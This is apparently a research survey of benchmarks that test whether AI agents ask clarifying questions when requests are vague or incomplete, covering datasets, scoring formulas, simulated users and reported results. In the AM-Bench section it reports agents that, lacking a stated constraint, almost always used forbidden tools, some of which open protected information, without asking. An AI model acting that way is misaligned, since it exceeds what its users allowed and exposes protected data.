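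ClarQ pairs each post and clarifying question with a solution to the original problem, but leaves out the poster's reply. Kumar and Black tested whether the questions were useful by having a system find the right solution among 100 candidates. It ranked the right one first 75.1% of the time using the post alone, and 79.1% of the time when they added the clarifying question. The system never saw a reply, so this gain can't come from learning what the poster wanted. The question probably just adds words that help the system find the solution.

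### AmbigQA's list of readings

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) asks systems to give every plausible answer to a question at once, so that the search isn't prolonged by clarifying questions. The system also has to rewrite the question to show which reading each answer belongs to. For example, if someone asks when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out, a complete response explains that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

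The dataset covers 14,042 questions that people had put to Google. Crowd workers searched Wikipedia for all the plausible answers to each one. For the test questions, two workers searched separately and a third checked and combined their lists. A question's different meanings can be hard to spot. For example, someone who asks how many sacks Clay Matthews has in his career may not know that a father and son of that name both played American football. The two searchers' lists often differed, with an average overlap score of 60.8 out of 100.

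To score a system, Min and colleagues compare its answers with the stored list:

$$P = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The system gives $m$ answers and the list has $n$. In the simplest version, $c_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is on the list and 0 if it isn't. Stricter versions reduce $c_i$ when the rewritten question differs from the stored one. A system that gives only the cinema date for *Harry Potter* has a precision $P$ of 1 and a recall $R$ of 0.5, so its $F_1$ is 0.67. The best model in 2020 scored 0.26 on questions with several answers, mainly because it left out most of the answers.

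Giving an answer for each possible meaning suits short factual questions, because readers can pick the meaning they had in mind. It also works for *Harry Potter* because there are only a few release dates to find. It would be less practical for "plan my free Saturday", where the system would have to write a whole plan for every combination of budget, transport and mood. Min and colleagues let workers skip questions that were "too subjective or too ambiguous". For questions about the "new" season of a series, they limited the list to the three latest seasons before 2018, so a system that correctly names the newest season today would get no credit.

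Later researchers used the same questions to test whether systems can ask for clarification. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) adds a clarifying question to each of 5,653 ambiguous questions. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, drafted the clarifying questions, and people corrected them where necessary. The system has to recognise the ambiguity, ask about it, and then answer according to the interpretation the user chooses.

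### Answers outside the list

The models in these early experiments are long out of date. Current language models write their own questions instead of choosing from a bank, and most newer benchmarks use a simulated user instead of a lookup table to answer them. The older data is still useful, though. Researchers have trained some of these simulators on Qulac, and Su and Cardie took their test questions from AmbigQA.

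Newer work still depends on having a list of acceptable readings. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) uses the known readings of a question to generate a reference clarifying question for scoring. This scoring excludes clear requests that have no limit on the number of good answers, since no finite list could cover them. It also excludes requests such as "Who won?", which are so vague that the reference becomes a general request for more detail.

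Stack Exchange posters were free to change their minds, so the data could include answers that a poster formed only because someone asked a clarifying question. But the record doesn't show whether a detail they added was new to them or something they had forgotten to mention.

Qulac cannot represent an answer in which the clarifying question changes what the user wants. Suppose a real user types "dinosaur" to find books, gets a question about museums, and decides to take the children to one instead. Qulac may well contain that question, because its builders also wanted questions about needs outside the listed facets, but the stored answer comes from a worker who is still looking for books. Even if someone added the new answer, the benchmark couldn't measure whether the question had led to better results, because it has no relevance judgments for a museum visit that isn't among the topic's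 facets.

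## Agent tasks with details removed

For Qulac, paid workers wrote every answer in advance. Agent benchmarks usually take the answers from the task itself. Their builders start with a task that has a known solution, delete or blur details in the request, check that agents now fail, and keep the original solution as the answer key.

### One bug report, step by step

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports, or *issues*, from 12 Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that a correct fix must pass. Human annotators had already judged that every issue contained enough information to solve it.

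GPT-4o summarised each issue, with instructions to make the summary too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue. One issue concerns `Header.fromstring`, a method that fails when a program gives it bytes (raw data) instead of text. Its summary leaves out the method's name and mentions only that some method fails on bytes, while a counterpart handles both text and binary data.

The agent then works in one of three settings. In the *Full* setting, it gets the original issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the *Hidden* setting, it gets only the summary and can't ask questions. In the *Interaction* setting, it gets the summary and can question a simulated user, also run by GPT-4o. The simulated user has the original issue, the discussion and a list of the files to change. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 asked which class or method was failing, the simulated user named `Header.fromstring`.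 If the answer isn't in its material, the simulated user replies that it doesn't have that information.

Finally, the agent edits the code and the benchmark runs the project's tests. An agent that finds the faulty method by searching the code passes just like one that asked about it.

All six models resolved more issues in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden setting, but fewer than in the Full setting. In the Interaction setting, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Because the prompt told the models that the user was holding back details and required them to ask questions, these scores measure how well a model uses the answers, not whether it would have asked without that instruction.

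To test that, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the models a mix of full and summarised issues and let them decide whether to ask questions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the summarised issues. When the prompt stressed that success depended on having every detail, that share fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly about only 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. The count covers only the first three turns, so it misses questions that agents ask later, after exploring the code.

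A model can sometimes fill a gap from memory. In an issue about two-digit years in web dates, Qwen 3 Coder correctly guessed the missing rule from its knowledge of internet standards. The issues are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) cites a paper about models remembering SWE-bench issues instead of reasoning about them, and a February 2026 OpenAI piece on why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability.

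### Choosing which details to remove

Vijayvargiya and colleagues made whole issues vaguer. In LHAW, from February 2026, Pu and colleagues instead remove one or two details at a time and test each resulting request separately. Their tasks come from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. They keep only tasks on which agents do reasonably well with the full request, so that later failures are more likely to come from the missing details.

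Gemini 3 Flash divides each request into short segments and labels them as goal, constraint, input or context. It also gives each segment two scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. *Criticality* is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value, and *guessability* is how easily the agent could work out the right one. Together they give a priority for removal:

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

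If the task fails unless the output file has a particular name, and the agent can't know that name without being told, the priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally important input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

These scores are only a model's estimates, so Pu and colleagues then run agents on each shortened request, typically three times. If every run fails, they call the gap *outcome-critical*. If the agent succeeds at least once but the results vary, the gap is *divergent*, and if it reliably succeeds, the gap is *benign*. They discard a request if all the runs reach the same answer and that answer correctly completes the shortened request. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age limit, it becomes a different task, which an agent completes correctly by listing all users.

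Deleting details from TheAgentCompany tasks produced 233 candidate requests, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. The published benchmark has 285 requests from all three sources, 121 of them outcome-critical.

The "outcome-critical" label depends on the agent, however. Without a user to ask, GPT-5.2 always failed on the 31 outcome-critical requests from SWE-Bench Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

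### Deleted details and vague ones

Pu and colleagues also compared deletion with two kinds of rewording, vague and generic. In one task, the agent has to format a spreadsheet with sky-blue header cells (colour code #87CEEB) and horizontally centred values. With both details deleted, the request is to change the header's background colour and make sure that all values "are in their cells". The vague request is for "a specific shade of blue" and centred values, and the generic request is for "an appropriate color" and values that are "suitably aligned".

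Vague requests were the hardest, even though they give the agent more information than requests with deletions. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of the requests with deletions, 27.5% of the generic ones and 19.2% of the vague ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make a confident but wrong assumption, while a deletion can make them notice that something is missing. For example, an instruction to put values "in their cells" is odd enough to make a careful reader stop.

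This comparison used only one model, and the agent apparently had no user to ask. Without one, noticing a gap could help only if the agent found the missing detail elsewhere, such as in another file. The published benchmark uses only deletion, so it excludes the wording that was hardest for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Success with and without a user

The table shows how often two of the five models succeeded at least once in three attempts. The last column is the share of runs with a user in which the model asked a question.

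| Source of tasks | Model | Full request | Shortened, no user | Shortened, with user | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 33.8% | 40.3% | 87% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
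| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

Access to a user helped most on MCP-Atlas, where Claude Opus 4.5's score on outcome-critical requests rose from 14% to 70%. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions often and gained 22 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing. With access to a user, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on the shortened SWE-Bench Pro requests than on the full ones, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable because some of the 75 original tasks appear more than once among the 100 shortened requests.

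The models would probably have asked less often if their instructions had not warned that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask the user for missing details. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and should rarely be disturbed. Its average score for partial progress was 64.9% with the waiting user and 56.0% with the busy one.

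### Missing goals, context and rules

An agent's performance also depends on its *harness*, the software that manages what the model sees and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks in October 2026. Each task has a full version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. With three attempts at each version, there were 20,160 runs.

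In one task, the full request is for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal requests a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to produce. In a sales-report task, the full request names the authoritative data source. The version with ambiguous context mentions "available sources", and the version with missing context omits both the source guidance and how to submit the report. In a scheduling task, the version with a missing constraint omits a ban on accessing certain material.

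Huang and colleagues separately check whether the agent completed the original task and whether it complied with all the original constraints. A run succeeds only if the agent does both. The table gives averages over all 20 combinations of model and harness.

| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success if users replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
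| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was unclear, most agents broke no rules but didn't finish the task. Unclear context made them process the most text, perhaps because they were comparing possible sources. When a constraint was missing, they finished as often as with the full request but almost always broke the unstated rule. The zero success rate overstates the agents' failure, because they had access to tools that the rule forbids and no instruction against using them. Some of these tools open protected information, and a cautious worker might have asked before using them, but the agents seldom asked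 when constraints were unclear.

The agents could ask questions, but nobody answered. The last column estimates what answers would have achieved. For each run in which the agent asked, Huang and colleagues replace the result with the average success of the same model and harness on the full version of the task:

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

Here $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and $F$ is the average success with the full request. If an agent stops to ask and fails, but succeeds in two of three attempts with the full request, the run counts as 0.67 instead of 0. This score is optimistic because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing details and that the agent then works as if it had known them from the start. In LHAW, the models usually scored lower than they did with the full request, even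 when a user could answer their questions.

In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three categories. This appears to contradict LHAW, but the comparisons differ. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues deleted or reworded the same detail, while AM-Bench's missing versions can omit the whole purpose of a task. AM-Bench also gave no reply to agents that stopped to ask, so they usually failed. With the estimated replies, agents succeed more often when goals are missing than when they are ambiguous (36.6% against 31.6%), which fits Pu and colleagues' suggestion that agents notice an obvious gap more easily. They still do worse when context or constraints are missing than when these are ambiguous.

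GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full requests, but they averaged only 17.0% and 13.6% over the six underspecified versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 24.8%, GLM-5.3 23.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 19.5%. The order stayed the same with the estimated replies, so the lack of replies doesn't explain why the two GPT models dropped in the ranking.

The harness also made a large difference. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked clarifying questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. NullClaw's average success was 2.3 percentage points below the Codex harness's without the estimated replies, but 6.4 points above it with them. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

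### Searching on instead of asking

A search agent that can't tell which of several things the user means can run another search instead of asking the user. *When Search Agents Should Ask* tests for this with DiscoBench, a June 2026 benchmark of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese. Its builders start with a question that takes several searches to answer and find a step where the right item closely resembles others. They replace the detail that identifies the item with one that the similar items share. For example, they might replace a detail that fits only one novel with a description that fits several novels by the same author. They also write a clue that identifies the right item, which the simulated user gives if the agent asks.

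These changes made the questions much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81.0% of unambiguous questions correctly but only 40.8% of those in DiscoBench. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 43.1% on DiscoBench. Models spotted false statements in questions more easily than descriptions that fitted several things, probably because the search results contradicted the false statements.

The benchmark also records what an agent does at each ambiguous step. On average across nine models, agents got past the step 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed directly, and 51.9% when they kept searching and then guessed. An agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates, and another search can't reveal which one the user meant.

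Asking had a large advantage for every model, though the benchmark favours asking by supplying a clue written to resolve the uncertainty. The evidence that extra searching hurts is weaker, because the agents chose when to keep searching and may have done so on the steps they found hardest. MiniMax M2.7 did slightly better with repeated searching than with a direct guess (51.5% against 50.0%).

### A separate agent that looks for gaps

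*HiL Bench*, by Elfeki and colleagues, also describes agents that fill gaps with confident assumptions. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tried to prevent this by adding a second agent to detect when a request lacks information. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the research, this agent monitors the record of the work so far, while the main agent explores the project and edits the code.

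In March 2026, Edwards and Schuster tested the system on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness. It resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that had to both notice the gaps and write the code. They reported 54.8% for an agent that couldn't ask questions and 70.4% for one with the full request. Removing details therefore lowered the rate by 15.6 percentage points, and asking questions recovered 14.6 of those points with the separate detector and 6.4 without it.

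Questions also came earlier with the detector. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, when it had probably already committed to an approach, whereas the system with the detector asked about 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages. That system asked nothing on 31% of the tasks and still resolved 77% of those, so it seems to have been fairly good at recognising when it didn't need help. In results from June 2026, a version using Kimi K2.6 also resolved 69.4%, but it asked 8.7 questions per task, while the Claude version asked 3.1 per task where it asked any. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation used by the second agent.

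*CONTRA* (2026), published in October, reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary questions. It compares that method with a new one on ClarifyCodeBench, using agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With both methods limited to five questions, the new one was better at asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones for all four agents. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, because ClarifyCodeBench scores the questions themselves, while SWE-bench's tests score only the finished code, and an agent can write working code without asking every question on a list.

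### The deleted text as what the user wants

If agents succeed on the full request but fail on the shortened one, that is good evidence that the deleted detail matters, at least for those agents. Benchmark builders can also check an agent's result objectively, for example with software tests, without judging whether its questions were good.

The recipe also assumes that the deleted text states what the user wants. This is reasonable for `Header.fromstring`, because the person who reported the bug knows which method failed, however the agent words its question. It is less certain for the sky-blue header, because someone who types "change the background color" may not have chosen a colour. If the agent suggested pale grey or dark green, they might happily pick green. The simulated user would still ask for #87CEEB, and a green header would fail the check.

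Pu and colleagues' filter for new tasks probably wouldn't remove this request. It discards a shortened request only if all the agents reach the same answer, and agents that are free to choose a colour may well choose different ones. DiscoBench largely avoids the problem by using only questions with verifiable answers and leaving subjective preferences to later work. All these benchmarks keep the goal fixed throughout the task, although some others change it midway.

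This method requires a complete written request. SWE-bench also contains real issues that annotators found too vague, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues couldn't use them because they had no complete versions for comparison. These issues tend to include more code, error messages and unfinished thoughts than GPT-4o's summaries. Some people who wrote the issues may not have worked out exactly what they wanted.

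## The simulated users who answer the questions

In benchmarks made by deleting details from a request, the simulated user answers from the deleted text. The benchmark's designers decide how much of that text the user reveals per question, how the user words it, and whether the user always cooperates. These decisions affect how much an agent can gain by asking, and they prevent the user from giving some answers.

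### Four ways to answer

The simplest simulated user ignores the content of the question. In WebShop, an agent shops in an online store. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) created WebShop-Clarification by removing details such as "black" and "leather" from half of the requests, leaving only the type of product and the price limit. The agent can request clarification at any point. If the request was shortened, the agent receives the complete original, whatever it asked. The simulated user can't give a partial answer, misunderstand the question or say that any colour will do.

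This design tests only whether an agent notices that something is missing. Matsnev had agents rate how incomplete each request was, from 0 to 1, and ask if the rating was at least 0.5. GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the shortened requests and GPT-5.1 on only 11%. Matsnev made a second benchmark from household tasks, with requests like "put a mug somewhere". GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of these, and three of the other four models also caught a larger share of the gaps than in the first benchmark. The word "somewhere" draws attention to the gap, while a request for a shirt under a certain price looks complete.

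A language model can respond to the question itself. Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani (2022), in *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation*, built a simulated user called USi by training GPT-2, an early language model, on data from Qulac and ClariQ. They describe its reply on turn $i$ as a function:

$$a_i = f(cq_i \mid in, q, H)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer, $cq_i$ is the system's clarifying question, $in$ is a written description of what the user needs, $q$ is the original query, and $H$ is the earlier questions and answers. In training, the model learned both to write a suitable answer and to tell it apart from an unsuitable one.

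USi can answer questions that aren't in Qulac's table of stored answers. Crowd workers found its answers about as natural and useful as human ones, and they improved search results by as much. But the people who wrote the human answers were also playing searchers with assigned needs. If USi works as intended, the simulated user's need never changes, so a user who needs dinosaur books can decline a museum in different words but can't become interested in one.

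*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the user's preferences harder to infer. Agents plan trips for a user played by GPT-4o, who has a stored list of preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. The user starts with only the basic facts of the trip, then reveals a preference when the agent asks about the right subject, or at random after several turns without progress. The user expresses these preferences indirectly. For example, someone who wants a direct flight mentions a packed schedule and a wish to spend little time in transit.

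For each part of the trip, the agent then chooses from search results that contain one best option, three acceptable ones and 15 that are wrong or irrelevant. The best option scores 1, an acceptable one 0.8 and any other 0. In 2025, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.33, after uncovering 27% of the preferences. When agents could submit several options and only the highest-scoring one counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although it uncovered only 15% of the preferences. So an agent can score much higher by guessing more often, without learning more about the user.

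Qian and colleagues observe that people often make requests "before fully formulating their goals". Their simulated user, however, has all its preferences from the start. It might not mention until late in the conversation that it wants a king-sized bed, but it can't change its mind about wanting one.

Real users also give answers that don't help. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write six kinds of reply to a clarifying question. In one example, a user wants a three-day trip, and the assistant asks about the destination, dates, budget and activities. A precise user wants to see temples in Kyoto from 12 to 14 March for about $800. A vague one says "Somewhere in Japan in early spring." A third asks whether Japan is safe instead of answering, and a fourth asks for a cheap trip but then contradicts this by asking for a fancy one. A fifth mistakenly thinks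 the Eiffel Tower is in Kyoto and wants to stay near it, and the sixth says "Anything is fine."

The benchmark consists of 6,120 dialogues written in advance. The tested model reads part of a dialogue and must either answer or ask another question. According to the answer key, it should answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after the other four kinds of reply. The dialogues have no stored intent for the model to recover, so a user who says "Anything is fine" may really have no preference. But no user can respond to the tested model's question, because the next reply is already written.

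Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly chose to answer after only 37% of precise replies and 36% of refusals. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, did so after 97% and 73%, but it also answered too early after most vague replies. Some of these errors are debatable. Even with the Kyoto details, an assistant could sensibly ask where the traveller is leaving from. A person who first wants a cheap trip and then a fancy one may still be deciding, but the benchmark can only count this as a contradiction.

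### Simulated customers and real ones

A simulated user may have the right goal but behave unrealistically, for example by being too patient, or it may have a definite goal when the person it represents has none. Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with people, but both tested only for unrealistic behaviour.

The studies used τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. The customer follows written instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has to follow the company's rules and make the right changes to its database. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, with three people per task. They then gave the same role to 31 language models. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

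The table compares the people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switched to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues turn such differences into scores by dividing the smaller figure by the average of both and multiplying by 100, so a model that matches people exactly scores 100. On polite words, where the figures are 15.3 and 49.0, GPT-4o would get 15.3 / 32.15 × 100, or about 48. Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores. Four cover the customer's behaviour, one compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, and one compares the ratings the two groups of customers gave the agent afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of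 people compared with each other scored 92.7.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating customers, reaching 77.8% with one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think simulated customers make the work too easy, because they give all their details at once and stay calm when the agent makes mistakes. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, where a person would say only that they need help with a return.

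Telling a model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini more lifelike in some respects, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

People also judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check had succeeded. Some people may not have noticed that the agent had made the wrong change in the database, but the check can also reject a reasonable solution that differs from the stored one.

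In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks where the agent had failed in all five earlier runs with a simulated customer to tasks where it had succeeded in all five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design.

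With the American participants, the agent's average was 45.2%, close to its average with simulated customers, but the results differed more at some difficulty levels. It succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, up from 0% with simulated customers, and in 39.0% at the level where it had scored 60%. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably chance, since a task that fails five times in a row may succeed on the sixth try even with the same simulator. Chance is a less obvious explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level had only three tasks.

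The simulated customers also matched some groups of people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across the difficulty levels, the average gap between simulated and real customers was 11.7 percentage points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

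In a separate experiment, Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This spread of nearly 9 points is large enough to matter when researchers compare agents tested with different simulators. The newer models may be better at playing a customer, or they may have seen τ-bench in training.

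Conversations with real and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with real customers and 40% of those with simulated ones. Real customers misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them. A benchmark whose customers follow instructions more closely will mostly reveal the agent's own mistakes and miss its trouble with confused people.

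In both studies, the people also worked from a written goal. A participant told to return a pair of shoes couldn't decide to keep them, even if the agent suggested a better use for them. The results therefore show how well language models imitate people who already know what they want.

### Planting faults in a simulator

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated users from sessions in which people brought their own projects, such as apps, games and designs. A language model reads each finished session and writes a profile of the person's goal, constraints, preferences, manner and reasons for stopping. A simulated user receives this profile, sends the person's original opening message and works with a new agent.

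This November 2026 paper tested whether existing ways of rating simulators would detect a bad one. It planted ten faults, one at a time. These included giving the simulated user a different goal and making it approve broken work, favour one agent, switch languages or state every requirement in its first two messages. A rating method caught a fault if at least one of its scores reliably fell. Methods from three earlier projects caught five or six of the ten. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index caught none, and the paper's own method caught all ten.

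That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because Zhou, Hsu and colleagues chose the faults and designed their method to address the gaps they found. Some differences were also small. When the simulated user stopped too early, the method scored the normal session above the faulty one in 56% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. The older methods' failures are more informative, since some of their combined scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work.

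The new method checks whether the simulator ranks agents as real users do, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps to the individual's goal, constraints and manner. No simulator was best at all three across 351 sessions. A simulator from an earlier project, SimulatorArena, came closest to real users' ranking of the agents. Among the profile-based simulators, the one running on Claude Sonnet 5 had the most realistic group behaviour, and the one running on GPT-5.6 Terra matched individual users most closely.

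Even so, the Terra version often behaved unlike the person it replaced. One real user wanted an app that displays a coloured aiming mark over a video game, and complained that the colour was "just like not updating". The simulated user wanted the same app but did part of the agent's job by telling it which line of code to fix.

### Goals read back from finished sessions

In the same paper, some simulated users start with goals that the real person didn't have at the start. One person was setting up a voice assistant and accepted a Colombian voice that the agent had chosen. After some problems with it, they asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. The simulated user asked for both the first time the subject came up.

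Zhou, Hsu and colleagues treat this as a requirement stated too early. Stating it later would make the conversation look more natural, but the simulated user would still have wanted the Mexican voice from the start, no matter how well the Colombian one worked. The paper points out that in another session, the agent picked two speech programs and the profile then listed them as the user's requirements.

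A third person wanted to start a YouTube channel but had no subject. They rejected the agent's first idea, then accepted its suggestion of alternate history. The simulated user talked to a different agent and also rejected the first idea, but chose internet mysteries. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues count this as a major departure from the user's goal, and they criticise two older measures for giving it the maximum score. But the real person might also have chosen internet mysteries if offered it. To pass this test, the simulated user would have to favour alternate history before anyone had suggested it.

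USi's formula helps explain why more realistic speech can't fix this. Training a simulator to be brief, vague or irritable changes $f$, the way it turns a need into an answer. The need, $in$, is still set before the first question and stays the same throughout the conversation. If an assistant asks the Saturday user "A hike or an exhibition?", a more lifelike simulator may hesitate or complain before replying, but its need will be the same as if the assistant had asked "Hills or a lake?".

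More realistic speech could make the problem harder to spot. A simulated user who says "Hmm, maybe the exhibition" sounds like someone making up their mind, even if "exhibition" was in the stored description from the start. To simulate a person who is really undecided, builders would have to leave some preferences open and let the conversation settle them. A few newer simulators do start with incomplete preferences. Checking such a simulator against people would require a different study, in which participants bring their own wishes and researchers record what they want before and after the questions.

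## How questions are scored and how the scores train models

After the simulated user answers, the benchmark can score the final result, the model's choice of question, or how closely the model's questions match a stored list of gaps.

Ambig-SWE's software tests score the final result, which also depends on coding skill and lucky guesses. A benchmark meant to measure question-asking therefore has to assess the questions too.

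### Picking a question from a list

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, use multiple choice. Each of their incomplete problems lacks one fact, and the model has to pick a question that would supply it. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many she has now. As equations, this is

$$y = x_0 - x_1, \qquad x_1 = 1$$

The model can ask for $x_0$ (how many eggs Janet started with), ask for $x_1$ (how many she ate), or answer that no question is needed. Only the question about $x_0$ is correct, because the problem already gives $x_1$. A program can find the correct options from the equations, so scoring needs no simulated user or judge.

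The problems include school math, logic puzzles, and planning tasks in which the model has to stack blocks without knowing their exact starting arrangement. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the best models in these tests from 2024 and early 2025, picked a right question for 91% of the math word problems, 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning tasks. The logic puzzles offer 38 options on average, so 50% is far above chance, but a simple search program that looked up to ten steps ahead got 99.8% of the puzzles right.

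Li and colleagues checked whether those models, now long out of date, could solve the same problems with the missing fact restored. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve every logic puzzle this way but picked the right question for only 37% of them, so a model can be good at solving problems and still be bad at noticing what information is missing.

Li and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that depend on taste, where they say "no universal 'right' question exists". Their format also helps the model a lot, because the model never has to think of a question and one question is always enough.

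### HiL-Bench's list of gaps

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) lets agents write their own questions and compares those questions with a list. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Half of their 300 tasks are coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and the other half come from BIRD, a set of plain-language questions that the agent has to turn into database queries.

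Annotators built three to five gaps, which the paper calls *blockers*, into each task, 1,131 in all. In 42% of them, information is missing, as when a task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a reference to countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern Californian schools that names schools in the south.

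Each gap has to meet seven criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could plausibly occur in real engineering or data work |
| Criticality | Work that leaves it open would be wrong or unusable |
| Objectivity | It has a "single unambiguous resolution" |
| Vast search space | The agent can't find the answer by guessing or trying out values |
| Independence | Its answer doesn't give away the answer to another gap |
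| No contamination | The answer appears nowhere in the material the agent can read |
| Non-contrived | It grows out of the existing task |

A common default such as port 8080 doesn't qualify, because an experienced developer would guess it. An exact colour code, as with the sky-blue header in LHAW, qualifies even though the user may have no particular colour in mind.

The researchers also tested each task with agents. They required the reference models to pass it no more than 5% of the time when they had no one to ask, and at least one model to pass it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

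Many gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps when it could only read the database tasks, and 61% when it could also open the databases. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs.

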